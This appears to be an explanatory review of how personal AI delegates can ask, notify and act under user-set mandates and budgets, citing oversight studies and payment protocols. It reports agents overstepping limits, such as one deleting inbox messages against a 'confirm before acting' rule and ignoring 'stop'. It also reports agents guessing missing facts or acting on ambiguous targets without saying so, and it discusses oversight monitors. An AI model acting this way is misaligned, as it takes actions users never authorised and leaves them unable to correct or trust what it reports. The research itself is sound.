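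The reason has to make sense to someone reading it without context. *The Decision Packet* describes a list of 15 decisions, with working buttons and marked recommendations, that its writer left unanswered because an agent had written the rows in its own test codes and jargon. Once the rows were rewritten in plain language, the writer decided all 15 in one sitting.

If the user will answer only five questions on Sunday, the delegate has to choose which five. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* proves that scoring each question separately can't always give the best order. In one example, the person answers one question at a time. Question A is urgent, but the agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer itself. Question B is a quarter as urgent, and the agent has only a 10% chance of answering it. With only these two questions, the person should answer A first. Adding a question C that only the person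 can answer changes the best first choice to B, because the agent will probably settle A and leave the person free for C.

These remedies are plausible, but *The Decision Packet* reports one person's experience with their own tool and doesn't measure how many bad recommendations got through. It also points out that a record of how someone answered can't show whether they understood the question.

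A saved answer can also go out of date, for example, if a fare rises between Sunday and Monday. The tool attaches each set of answers to the version of the list the user saw, and rejects the answers if the list has changed.

### Daily digests and question queues

Several products and home-made tools deliver a daily digest, but these digests often contain only information, with no decisions for the user to make. Google's digest, Daily Brief, was not yet available to everyone in July, according to Goodman's *How Google's Daily Brief works and how to set it up* (2026). The software company Unless offers something closer to batched review. Its help page, *Messages*, describes a daily briefing in which an agent gives a team the items that need human judgment, along with other news.

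In *AI Bot Cuts School Email Volume 97% to One Daily Digest*, Cross (2026) describes a bot used by Geoff Cox, an engineering leader in Seattle, and his wife. It replaced more than 30 school emails a week, plus a messaging app, with about seven digests. The bot can read Cox's email and calendar, but it never replies to the schools or changes a calendar event. The important failures were omissions, such as when the bot skipped a source in a digest without noting the gap. Cox wrote a new rule after each omission and enforced several of them with automated checks.

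An omission is hard for the user to notice, because a digest with a missing item looks like one from a day with less to report. In *Blame My AI Agent*, Siegler (2026) expects "my AI agent didn't flag this for me" to become a common excuse. A delegate can make omissions easier to spot by listing the sources it checked, any it couldn't reach, and how many decisions it made without asking.

Users can also keep postponing the review. Siegler used to clear his inbox every day by "snoozing" emails until later, and thinks he probably spent more time managing email than answering it. A question the user postpones every Sunday also takes up their time, so the delegate should show how often they have postponed it and what will happen if they do so again.

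## Is telling the user afterwards enough?

A saved question delays an action until the user answers. With an after-the-fact notice, the delegate acts first, and the user has to respond only if they object. This suits actions that are hardly worth a question, and it takes little of the user's attention as long as the delegate is right. If the delegate is wrong, the user has to recognise the mistake from the notice.

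An undo window depends on a notice too, but a delegate can also send one when there is nothing left to reverse.

### What a notice has to contain

"Meeting moved" is too little for the user to judge whether the delegate was right. A useful notice has four parts, shown here for a call with Dana:

| Part | Example | What it allows the user to do |
|---|---|---|
| What the delegate did | "I moved your Tuesday call with Dana to Friday at 3 p.m. and told her." | Compare the result with what they wanted |
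| What it assumed | "I assumed that you work on Friday afternoons." | Spot a false assumption |
| What else it considered | "You were both also free on Thursday at 10." | Choose another option |
| How to reverse it | "You can move it back here. Dana has seen the new time, so I would send her an apology." | Respond in time, knowing what it will cost |

Stating the assumption in the notice matters most when the delegate's mistake comes from something it didn't know. A user who sees only "Friday at 3 p.m." has to remember that they collect their children on Fridays. Adding "I assumed that you work on Friday afternoons" shows them the delegate's false belief.

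Dana needs some of this information too, but not the rest of the user's diary. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue that a person affected by an agent's action should be able to learn what the agent did, on whose authority, which organisation is responsible and how to get the action corrected.

### Notices and logs

A pushed notice reaches the user as a message or an alert. A log holds the same facts, but the user has to open it. Logs are attractive because they don't interrupt the user, but the user needs a reason to look.

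Users often check an agent's record only when something seems wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at Microsoft Research of people checking a web agent's work. In the first, several participants examined the agent's record only if the result looked unlikely or incorrect. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided to trust it anyway. When a delegate makes a plausible mistake, such as accepting dinner with a host the user has been avoiding, the user has no reason to open the log.

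Pushing a notice for each of the week's 40 actions would bring back the interruptions the design is supposed to avoid. The delegate should therefore push a notice when a quick response could still change something, for example when a restaurant booking is free to cancel until noon. A change to a private reminder can go into a daily summary, with the full log available for anyone who wants the details.

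Neither is much help unless the user can act on what they read. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public sources on AI agents, mostly research papers. Of these, 37 clearly showed a record of the agent's actions, but only 2 clearly showed a way to recover from a wrong action, and only 1 a way to challenge one. They had selected sources that described their systems in detail, and companies may have controls they don't publish. Still, the gap supports their warning that even with a detailed record, users can be left to find and repair mistakes when it is too late to intervene.

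### How well people check finished work

The three Microsoft studies each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. They used Magentic-UI, a web agent that records its steps with screenshots.

In the first study, participants gave the agent several tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Of 12 completed attempts, 10 ended in a wrong answer. In six of these, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right figure. In another task, the record listed three items in a food order. The participant believed it, but the basket held only two.

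The second study compared three shorter summaries of the record, which the researchers made by hand: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written explanation linked to screenshots, and a checklist of the answer's requirements followed by the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the explanation and 65% with the checklist. The checklist also took longest, at almost nine minutes per answer. Participants used each format on different tasks, so these figures are only suggestive.

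For the third study, the researchers built a new display that linked the checklist to the full record. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with the new display and four with the ordinary one. Half of the eight answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary display | New display | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when participants caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | 0.65 |
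| Time taken over all answers | 233 s | 221 s | 0.29 |
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Confidence when participants missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

An effect size here is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the results. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With so few people, the uncertainty is large. The 95% intervals for time savings and accuracy include zero, while the interval for confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88.

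People found errors somewhat faster, but there is no good evidence that they found more of them. Judging by the published averages, participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, a catch rate of 54%. Accuracy rose four points because they accepted two correct answers that they had rejected with the ordinary display. Those who missed an error also became surer that there was none.

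Checking at this pace would also take far too long for routine use. At 221 seconds each, reviewing the delegate's 40 weekly actions would take almost two and a half hours. Most calendar changes are easier to check than a price comparison, but even a quarter of that time is more than the 22 minutes a week that the most careful form of per-action approval would take.

### Why a reasonable-looking process misleads

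When participants in the second Microsoft study accepted a wrong answer, their most common explanation was that the agent's process looked reasonable. In the aquarium task, for example, the agent looks up the ticket prices, adds up four visits and subtracts the cost of the passes. The user agrees with every step because they would have done the same, but they can't tell from those steps that the agent made up the child's price.

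A summary of the process mostly describes the agent's method, but many errors are in how it carried out a single step. People also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether the text matched the screenshot, and missed errors elsewhere. The new display may have made them more confident by putting a green tick beside each requirement the agent assessed as met, even when that assessment was wrong.

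Experienced programmers take the same shortcut. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers rarely watched their agents live, and they talked more about reviewing finished work than about any other kind of oversight. Several treated the agent's plan as an accurate record of what it had done.

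Full review was hard work. The developers understood code less well when they hadn't written it, and after each correction they felt they had to reread everything, because the agent might have changed other parts. They reviewed more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read every line of code that colleagues would depend on, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

Agents have improved a great deal since those interviews, but a more capable agent doesn't make unfamiliar work easier to read. A personal delegate could likewise make users unfamiliar with their own affairs. After it has answered their routine email for a month, they may not remember what they have promised to whom, so they may not notice when a new reply contradicts an old one.

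Participants in the Microsoft studies valued a list of the agent's assumptions and of the things it had looked for but not found. Even a reasonable method can produce a wrong result at these points. A notice about the aquarium should therefore begin "I couldn't find the child's price, so I estimated it", before describing any steps. Such a list doesn't fully solve the problem. One participant in the third study accepted an answer because the requirements and assumptions all made sense.

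### Showing the evidence

A notice can take the user to the pages the agent relied on instead of describing what the agent did. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) built a system that does this for web agents. They first reviewed the records of 96 tasks by hand and found that an agent took about 12 steps per task on average, but only 3 of them mattered for checking the answer. The rest were things like loading home pages, scrolling and abandoned searches.

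HANSEL works in three stages:

1. A language model reads the record and selects the pages that led to the answer.
2. HANSEL reopens each page as a live website and repeats the agent's actions there, so that the same search terms and filters are in place.
3. It highlights the relevant details in red.

In one example, a user asks for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. The reopened page shows that the agent searched in Highland Park, a different city. The user can change the location there and keep the student filter and the sorting by price.

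Zhang and colleagues tested HANSEL with 14 people, who each checked eight answers, half of them wrong. They used HANSEL for four answers and an ordinary chat window with links to the agent's sources for the other four. With HANSEL, the average time on tasks they got right fell from 168 to 130 seconds. Overall accuracy rose from 75.0% to 82.1%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. When the agent was wrong, participants submitted the right answer in 17 of 28 cases with the chat window and 19 of 28 with HANSEL. Their average confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7.

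Much as in Microsoft's results, people worked faster and felt more confident, but there was little sign that they caught more mistakes. Some participants only checked that the agent had taken the steps they expected. HANSEL also missed about 14% of the pages that mattered, and a user who sees a tidy selection has no reason to suspect that any are missing.

A delegate could still use the idea to make checking quicker. A hotel notice might link to the search page with the dates and town filled in, so the user can easily spot a wrong town. Because a live page can change after the booking, the delegate should also save the price it saw. If it decided without looking anything up, it will have no page to show, and the user can treat that as a warning.

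### Picking out what deserves a look

Even when checking is faster, the user still has to work out which of forty actions to check. A second AI model could read the delegate's record and pick out the decisions that the user would want to know about. This monitor would select what to report, unlike the automated reviewer that blocks dangerous commands.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested such monitors on software projects with AgentMonBench, a benchmark they built with three sets of 100 cases. In the first set, they deleted requirements from a project's instructions, and the monitor had to find the choices that the remaining instructions didn't settle. In the second, they changed what the code did in ways that its existing tests didn't detect. The third set, which is closest to a delegate's situation, uses real sessions cut off just before the user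 objected to something the agent had done. The monitor had to identify the decision the user was about to object to.

Sun and colleagues also devised a way to organise the record for the monitor. A program sorts a session into units that connect what the user asked for, what the agent did and what it replied, and then groups the units by task. Each unit links back to the original record so that a person can check it.

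With the plain record, the eight models tested found at least one relevant piece of evidence in an average of 51% of the real sessions. With the organised record, the average was 56%, and all eight models improved. The best models reached 61%. Longer sessions were harder. For the three models that the researchers examined more closely, the rate with the plain record fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third. Organising the record raised the rate for the longest third to 53%.

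Sun and colleagues added the method to OpenAI's Codex for five research tasks. In one task, an online connection check had passed only because the program reused a stored reply. Codex reported this only with the added review, and the same was true of the key problem in each of the other four tasks. These five cases illustrate the method's effect but don't measure it.

A monitor that misses four complaints in ten is too unreliable to decide by itself what the user hears about. It could move doubtful items to the top of a daily summary that still lists everything. Like the automated reviewer, it would also miss wishes the user never wrote down.

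### Whether agents report their own doubts

The delegate is best placed to know when it was unsure, so it should say so in its notice. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, make this part of a rule for when an agent may act. Each assumption behind the action must be one that the agent has seen to be true, that the user has settled, or that the agent tells the user about while they can still undo the action.

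In the main example, a user says "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva". The search shows one reservation but reports that two match. An agent that cancels the reservation shown may cancel a different Sophia Silva's flight.

To test disclosure, the researchers told 13 models that the action was reversible and gave them a tool to restore the record. Twelve of the 13 acted in at least some runs despite the second match, and 11 of those 12 mentioned that match in at most half of the runs in which they acted. On requests that named one clear target and then an ambiguous one, four models acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the action was reversible. Making an action reversible therefore doesn't ensure that the user will hear about a doubt that could be a reason to reverse it.

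These were mostly older or smaller models. In the version without undo, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra always looked up the second reservation and never cancelled either one. Zhao and colleagues didn't run the disclosure test on these three models, so it isn't known how openly they would report a doubt after acting on it.

Better models still can't warn the user about an ambiguity they have no evidence of. When the search returned only the first reservation, with no sign of a second, the same three models cancelled it in 93% to 100% of runs. The delegate can address this by describing what it acted on in enough detail for the user to recognise it. If the user's Sophia was flying to Denver, "I cancelled Sophia Silva's 9:40 flight to Boston on 3 June" would show them the mistake, while "I cancelled Sophia Silva's flight" would reassure them.

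### When the user wanted to be asked

Even a prompt and accurate notice about a correct action can lower a user's trust in the delegate. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Foundations of Proactive Agents* by asking 30 students and professionals to read accounts of an agent's week and rate their trust in the agent from 1 to 5, as if they were its user.

In one account, a user taking a language class tells the agent to always ask before adding a review session to the calendar. On day 2 the agent asks first. On day 4 it adds a session in a free slot and sets a reminder without asking, then reports exactly what it did. The user can delete both entries.

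Across the accounts, trust fell by 1.86 points on average when an agent that had respected the user's wishes about initiative went against them, although the outcome was always correct. Trust rose by only 1.27 points when an agent returned to the right level of initiative. When an agent acted appropriately, then inappropriately, then appropriately again, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, even though participants rated the final action as highly appropriate.

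The average fall covers both agents that acted without required approval and agents that kept asking after the user had told them to go ahead. Participants were more forgiving of the needless questions. Oh and colleagues had them choose between an agent that did flawless work but ignored the user's wishes about approval and one that respected those wishes but left out a detail. When the user had required approval, 68.3% of choices went to the less complete agent that asked. When the user had told the agent to act alone, only 15.0% went to the less complete agent that did so, and most went to the flawless agent that asked needlessly.

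This fits the regret of the students whose agent emailed a professor without a preview, and in this study the user's instruction was explicit. However, the participants were reading about someone else's week and took on preferences the researchers had written. Someone who had forgotten giving the instruction might be less bothered, and someone whose own calendar the agent had changed might be more bothered.

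In 97.8% of cases, the same participants would accept help that an agent prepared while they were asleep or away, even if it needed about 20 minutes of correction the next day. They accepted only 26.7% of offers of correct help that would compete with what they were doing. But the overnight work was things like a write-up of someone's work history, which the user could inspect before using. The result therefore supports preparing drafts overnight, but is weak evidence about whether people would welcome a morning message saying that the delegate had already sent the drafts.

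### What the user keeps

An after-the-fact notice can fully provide one of the four parts of control, which is knowing what was done. It can also help the user set limits for next time if it lets them reply with more than "undo", such as "right, but ask me first" or "never on Fridays". "Undo" alone is ambiguous, because the user may have disliked the new time or disliked that the delegate chose it. The language student would have wanted to keep the session and object only to the delegate choosing the time.

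By the time the notice arrives, the AI has already acted, and the user may not be able to reverse what it did. In the example week, they can't reverse 14 of the 40 actions. If the week's four mistakes are spread evenly across the actions and the user catches 54% of them, as in the third Microsoft study, they will fix about 1.4, learn of another 0.8 that they can't reverse, and miss the remaining 1.8. Even if the user caught every mistake, there would still be 1.4 a week that they could only apologise or pay for.

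## Can the user settle matters in advance with rules and budgets?

A standing mandate lets the user decide on many actions beforehand, whereas a notice after the fact may come too late for an objection to help. For example, if the user says "reorder household goods from our usual two shops, up to $50 per purchase and $200 a month", the delegate doesn't have to ask about every packet of coffee. The mandate also gives the delegate the authority to buy, which even a confident prediction that the user would approve does not.

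### The parts of a mandate

A mandate that a delegate can apply without guessing has six parts:

| Part | Household purchases | Meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: which actions it covers | Replacing goods from two named shops | Moving meetings with colleagues |
| Limit: how much or how many | $50 per purchase, $200 a month | Three moves a week |
| Conditions: what else must be true | The user has bought the item before | The new slot is free and in the same week |
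| Expiry: when it ends by itself | 31 March | The end of the project |
| Revocation: how the user ends it sooner | A button in the wallet app | A button in the calendar |
| Edge: what happens just outside it | Ask about the purchase | Add the question to the next review |

When setting up a mandate, it is easy to overlook what happens when a purchase exceeds the limit or the user revokes the mandate. If the usual coffee goes up to $52, above the limit, the delegate could ask, skip it or buy a smaller bag. The smaller bag is within the limit but may not be what the user wants, so the user should specify in the mandate which to do. Revocation stops only later actions, so an order the delegate placed a minute earlier will still arrive unless someone cancels it.

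A mandate can also forbid things ("never write to my landlord"). Users of Electric Elves, an early research project with office agents, could set similar safety constraints.

### What a budget guarantees

In the example week, the delegate makes six purchases of under $50 each. At that rate, without a monthly limit, it could spend almost $1,300 a month on things the user didn't want. With limits of $50 per purchase and $200 a month, the most the user can lose in a month with n purchases is the smaller of n × $50 and $200. This holds even if every prediction is wrong or a fraudster takes control of the delegate.

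But a budget limits the worst-case loss and does little to prevent ordinary mistakes. Suppose the purchases average $20. Six a week comes to 26 a month, or $520, and a delegate that is wrong one time in ten wastes about $52 of that. A $200 budget would run out after ten purchases, around the twelfth day, and block the other 16, about 14 of which would have been right. A $600 budget would allow all 26 and still cap the loss. If the delegate is usually right, the user should therefore set the budget a little above normal spending.

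Under a limit of $200 per calendar month, the delegate can spend $200 on 31 January and another $200 the next day. A limit of $200 in any 30 consecutive days prevents this.

A budget also limits only spending. A $15 bouquet can fit the budget and still embarrass the user if the card has the wrong name on it. Emails have no price, and capping their number doesn't limit the harm each one can do. With a limit of five a day, the first could still turn down a job. A mandate for email has to restrict who the delegate writes to and what about. For instance, it could allow the delegate only to confirm appointments the user has already accepted.

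### Buying something while the user is away

The guarantee holds only if something other than the delegate checks the limits. The most detailed public design for payments is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open protocol that Google announced in September 2025. Its current version allows "Human Not Present" purchases.

The names of AP2's mandates changed between versions. An older home page lists an Intent Mandate, a Cart Mandate and a Payment Mandate. The current page has a Checkout Mandate for what the agent may buy and a Payment Mandate for how it may pay. Each has an open stage, which sets conditions before there is a basket, and a closed stage, which authorises one particular basket. The old Intent Mandate corresponds roughly to an open Checkout Mandate, and the old Cart Mandate to a closed one.

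The sample data in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describe the purchase of a limited-edition pair of trainers. Adapted to a personal delegate, and following the steps in AP2's *Flow Examples*, the purchase goes like this:

1. The delegate writes down the conditions: one pair of this shoe, from this shop, for at most $200, within the next hour.
2. A "trusted surface", which is a screen run by ordinary software and not by a language model, shows the conditions to the user. The user confirms, for example with a fingerprint, and the software signs the two open mandates. Anyone who later changes them will invalidate the signature.
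3. The user goes into a meeting. The shoes go on sale at $199, the delegate fills a basket, and the shop sends back a signed statement of its contents and price.
4. The delegate makes two closed mandates for exactly this basket and signs them with its own digital key. The open mandates name that key, so a thief who copies them can't use them.
5. The credential provider, such as the digital wallet that holds the user's card, checks the Payment Mandates and issues a payment token. The card network may check them too.
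6. The shop checks the Checkout Mandates against the basket and passes the token to its payment processor, which checks that the token belongs to this purchase. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

The shop can check the item, the quantity and whether the user allowed this shop. The payment companies can check the amount, the payee, the card and the date. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires all of them to run these checks in deterministic code, which always gives the same answer for the same input, even if they use AI for other things. The price ceiling is in the Payment Mandate, which goes to the payment companies. This helps the buyer, because a shop that knew the ceiling would have a reason to charge the full $200.

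If the shop can't tell whether a basket meets the mandate's conditions, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the basket in person, so the design falls back on per-action approval in unclear cases.

After the purchase, the mandates and receipts remain as evidence of what the user signed, what the delegate bought, and what the shop and the processor accepted. A hash links these records. It is a short code computed from the basket, and it changes if anyone alters the basket. The specification doesn't cover how long the parties must keep the records or who should win a dispute.

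The evidence helps the user most when the delegate has broken the mandate, for example by buying a different shoe. It helps less when the purchase was wrong but within the limits. If the conditions listed the wrong size and the user confirmed them without noticing, the record proves that the user authorised that size. The protocol also lets the delegate's provider sign in place of the user, who then has to trust that the provider signed what the user approved on screen.

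### Who keeps the running total

A limit on each purchase is simpler to check than a budget, because a budget requires someone to track what the delegate has already spent. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the budget as a total for the mandate's whole life and describes no monthly reset. The mandate can also state how often the delegate may pay, but "monthly" there means that payments must be a month apart. To set limits of $50 per purchase and $200 a month, the user would sign a new mandate each month with a $50 maximum per payment, a $200 budget, payments on demand and an expiry date at the end of the month.

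An agent could also try to use one open mandate for several baskets at once, before anyone has updated the total. According to AP2's documentation, developers should prevent this in the agent's non-language-model code, and payment companies may reject overlapping requests but don't have to. If the payment company doesn't track the total, the limit depends on the software of the agent it is supposed to restrain.

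An older UK design, the variable recurring payment, handles limits per period better. It lets a bank customer authorise a company to take payments of varying size from their account. The customer logs in to the bank once and approves a maximum per payment, a maximum per period (such as a week or a month) and often an end date. The bank refuses any payment that would exceed these limits, and the customer can cancel through the bank or the company. Since 2022, the largest UK banks have had to support these payments for moving money between a customer's own accounts, for example into savings at the end of the month.

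| | AP2, version 0.2 | Variable recurring payment |
|---|---|---|
| Limit per payment | Yes | Yes |
| Total limit | For the life of the mandate | Per period, such as a month |
| Limit on what the money buys | Yes, down to particular items | No |
| Who checks | Shop, credential provider, network and payment processor | The customer's bank |

For a household budget, the bank's monthly count is the stronger guarantee, because one institution outside the delegate holds both the money and the total. But the bank can't tell whether the money was spent on coffee or concert tickets. The two designs would work well together, with the shop checking purchases against an item list and the bank enforcing a monthly cap.

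### A protocol on its way to becoming a standard

In April 2026, Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* announced version 0.2 at the same time and gave the example of an agent that buys limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale. The alliance also received Verifiable Intent, a framework from Mastercard that Google helped develop (FIDO Alliance, 2026). Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group working on both. According to Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, AP2 defines how a user's consent is expressed and passed on, and Verifiable Intent defines how others can check it.

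The alliance described the two contributions as an initial foundation for its members to review and develop, so AP2 is not yet a finished FIDO standard. In September, the alliance's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, was still urging the industry to set open standards for delegated purchases, in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026).

Card companies are also working on this through EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for card payments and has published a draft framework for agent payments. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorised an agent to do. Until they do, a user can't count on a shop to enforce a signed list of items, but can use a separate card with a $200 limit, which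 is less precise but works now.

### Why the model can't enforce its own rules

Telling the delegate to follow a rule doesn't guarantee that it will, and no bank checks an email before the delegate sends it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* begins with a case from 2026 in which such an instruction failed. Meta's AI safety director had told an OpenClaw agent to "confirm before acting", but the agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

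The condition and the revocation in her mandate both failed, and both existed only as messages to the model. A model usually follows such messages, but it can misread them, give them too little weight or lose them in a long conversation. Her expertise in AI safety gave her no extra protection, because the weakness came from keeping the rules in messages, not from how she worded them.

The rule has to be enforced somewhere the model can't override it. The simplest way is to give the delegate permission to read and label email but not delete it. A more flexible way is to put a separate program between the delegate and the user's accounts. The program holds each deletion until the user taps "yes", even if the model misinterprets or loses the rule. The user can revoke the mandate by withdrawing the delegate's access, which works even if the model doesn't respond to the word "stop".

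The AP2 documentation takes the same view of payments. It assumes that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection (malicious instructions in text that an agent reads), so developers must treat every language model, including the user's own agent, as a potential attacker.

Ting Yan, who wrote the study that describes the inbox case, built a program of the second kind. It works in three steps:

1. When the agent connects to a tool, a language model reads the tool's name and description and labels its consequences, such as spending, sending or deleting.
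2. When the agent tries to use the tool, the program looks up the user's rule for each label. If several rules apply, the strictest one wins.
3. The program lets the action through, asks the user or blocks it. If there is no rule, or the label is uncertain, it asks.

The rules are firm, but the program that labels the tools sometimes mislabels them. Yan simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action and found that the program failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule should have covered. Sending uncertain cases to the user cut this to 11%. The program also labels each tool rather than each use of it, so it can't distinguish an email to the user's sister from one to a journalist. Yan concludes that it isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself. For a personal delegate with a dozen tools, the developer could avoid most of the problem by having a person check each label once.

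### What happens when people write the rules

Perfect enforcement doesn't make up for a user's poor choice of rule. In August 2026, Yan tested this with 113 American adults who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, a trip to the airport and some tidying up afterwards. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The user's requests called for 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading the user's bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

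Participants used one of three designs. The first group approved or refused every action. For the second group, an AI model had sorted the actions in advance, letting eight run and sending ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group first wrote a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time, fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

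| | Approving every action | AI sorting | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Permission requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the participant was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The rules cut requests by about 40%, but they protected people less than approving every action did. After statistical adjustment, the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1), which meant about 1.4 more unwanted actions per person in a single day. The time saving was too uncertain to rely on, though a user who kept the same rules for months would write them only once.

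The main reason is that most of the rules only told the assistant to ask. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went through, participants approved 133 when the assistant asked, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

The categories were broad, which explains some of this. "Never spend money" would have blocked the ride the user had asked for, and "always" would have let the delegate buy the lounge pass. But no request called for reading private information, so "never" would have blocked only two cases of overreach. Even for that category, 23 of the 35 chose "ask".

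It is harder to explain why people with rules approved more when asked. People who had chosen "never" weren't asked, so the people who answered were a more permissive group. That explains at most part of the difference, because 60% of all overreach in this condition went through, even counting the automatic blocks, compared with 40% when people were asked about every action. Writing the rules may have made people feel that the assistant was already under control. Participants reported a high sense of control in all three designs, but the experiment can't establish the cause.

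Some of the approvals may have been genuine choices. A participant offered $12 travel insurance may have decided that they wanted it, and an action the user knowingly approves is hardly unauthorised. Still, some people approved things they had rejected in principle. Before the simulated day, participants had judged examples of each kind of action. They later approved 24 of the 56 requests for kinds of action that they themselves had said the assistant should never take by itself.

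The study has other limits:

- Recruitment wasn't fully random. Yan first assigned people to all three designs at random, then recruited more people for the rules group alone. In the original sample, only 16 people wrote rules. The gap was larger there, at 25.0 points, so the later recruits didn't create it.
- The rules group also blocked 14.5 points less overreach than the AI-sorting group, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.
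- The sorting model only decided which actions the participants saw. It never blocked anything, unlike the automated reviewers in coding tools, so the result says little about them.
- Nobody's own money or messages were at stake, and seven bad actions in 18 is far more than a good delegate would propose.

The experiment is therefore evidence against broad rules with an easy "ask" option, not against mandates in general. Participants could not write "up to $40 for the airport ride and nothing else", which would have allowed the ride and blocked the insurance and the lounge pass. A plain budget would have done worse. The three purchases cost $72 together, and each was under $50, so the example mandate's limits would have allowed them all if its scope had been "travel".

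Yan suggests that the screen for writing rules should show examples of what an "ask" rule would send back to the user and estimate how often that would happen. The assistant could also propose narrower rules while it works. For example, after the user has approved several messages to the same person, it could offer to send later messages to that person without asking, while still asking about new recipients. The user should have to confirm the new rule explicitly, because repeated approvals may only reflect habit.

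### Vague limits

An example instruction in the AP2 documentation is to buy two concert tickets for no more than $1,000 and "make sure we're close to the main stage". A payment company can check the $1,000 limit, but nobody can check "close" until someone decides which seats count. AP2's Checkout Mandate lists acceptable items, so the delegate would have to turn "close" into particular seats or blocks before the user signs.

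This translation is a prediction of what the user means, and the user's signature makes it binding. If the delegate counts row 30 as close, the shop will accept row 30. The screen should therefore show the result ("blocks A to C, rows 1 to 15") rather than the user's own words, which would look right even if the delegate had misunderstood them.

If a mandate is vague, as in "buy what we need, within reason", the delegate has to judge its own authority each time. Its prediction of what the user wants, which the mandate was supposed to restrain, then also sets the limit. A good mandate can include vague wishes as long as it sets firm limits around them. With "good seats, blocks A to C, $1,000 including fees", the delegate uses its judgment to pick seats, but a mistake can't take it outside the blocks or over the price. "Including fees" matters because two $480 tickets cost $1,030 once a $35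 booking fee is added to each.

### Many small actions within the rules

A delegate can follow every rule and still produce a result that its user would have refused. If the limit is $50 per purchase, four orders of $45 are each allowed, although the user would have wanted to hear about a $180 total. The delegate may not be trying to evade the limit, only ordering each item when it runs low. A monthly limit catches this, but a user with separate $200 monthly limits for groceries, gifts and books has still put $600 a month at risk, so they also need one limit for everything.

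The same thing happens without money. Suppose the delegate may move any meeting to a free slot in the same week. It could make 20 changes in a week that are each harmless but together fill every free morning. No single notice would show the problem. The mandate should limit the result as well as the action, for instance by keeping three mornings a week free, and the software should check that limit before each change.

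### Renewal dates

A mandate without an expiry date stays in force until someone ends it, even if the user's circumstances change. A user who lets the delegate accept invitations from a running club may have stopped running by the spring. With an expiry date, the user has to decide whether to renew the mandate. The AP2 specification recommends the shortest expiry that still allows the agent to finish its task, and the sample mandate for the trainers lasts an hour.

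A mandate that expires after an hour makes sense for buying one pair of shoes but not for groceries. Someone with five mandates that expire monthly has to make 60 renewals a year, more than one a week, and after a few months they may renew them as carelessly as they once approved single actions. Quarterly expiry cuts the renewals to 20 a year. The user can keep shorter periods for mandates where a mistake would be expensive.

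When the delegate asks to renew a mandate, it can also report how the mandate has worked. A user who is asked only "Renew the grocery budget?" is likely to say yes. A summary such as "I made 22 purchases for $410, two items were returned, and I had to ask you four times because the price was over $50" gives the user reasons to change the limit or narrow the scope.

A subscription can keep renewing after the mandate expires. A free trial costs nothing on the day the delegate accepts it, so it passes any limit per purchase, but if it then renews at $15 a month, it costs $180 a year. The shop may charge the later payments directly to the stored card, bypassing the delegate and its mandate. The user can avoid this by forbidding purchases that renew automatically, or by having the delegate count a full year's payments against the limit and put the cancellation date in the calendar when it signs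 up.

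## What should the delegate do when the user does not answer?

A mandate that requires the delegate to ask about any purchase over $50 doesn't specify what to do if the user never replies. The same problem arises when drafts and saved questions go unanswered. The delegate needs a rule for these cases, because waiting indefinitely can do as much harm as acting wrongly.

### Electric Elves

In 2000, a research group at the University of Southern California gave its members personal delegates named Friday, in a project called Electric Elves. Each Friday could reschedule its user's meetings, volunteer the user for talks and order lunch. It tracked the user's location by GPS and sent questions to their workstation, handheld computer or phone. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) reports that ten people used the system heavily from June to December.

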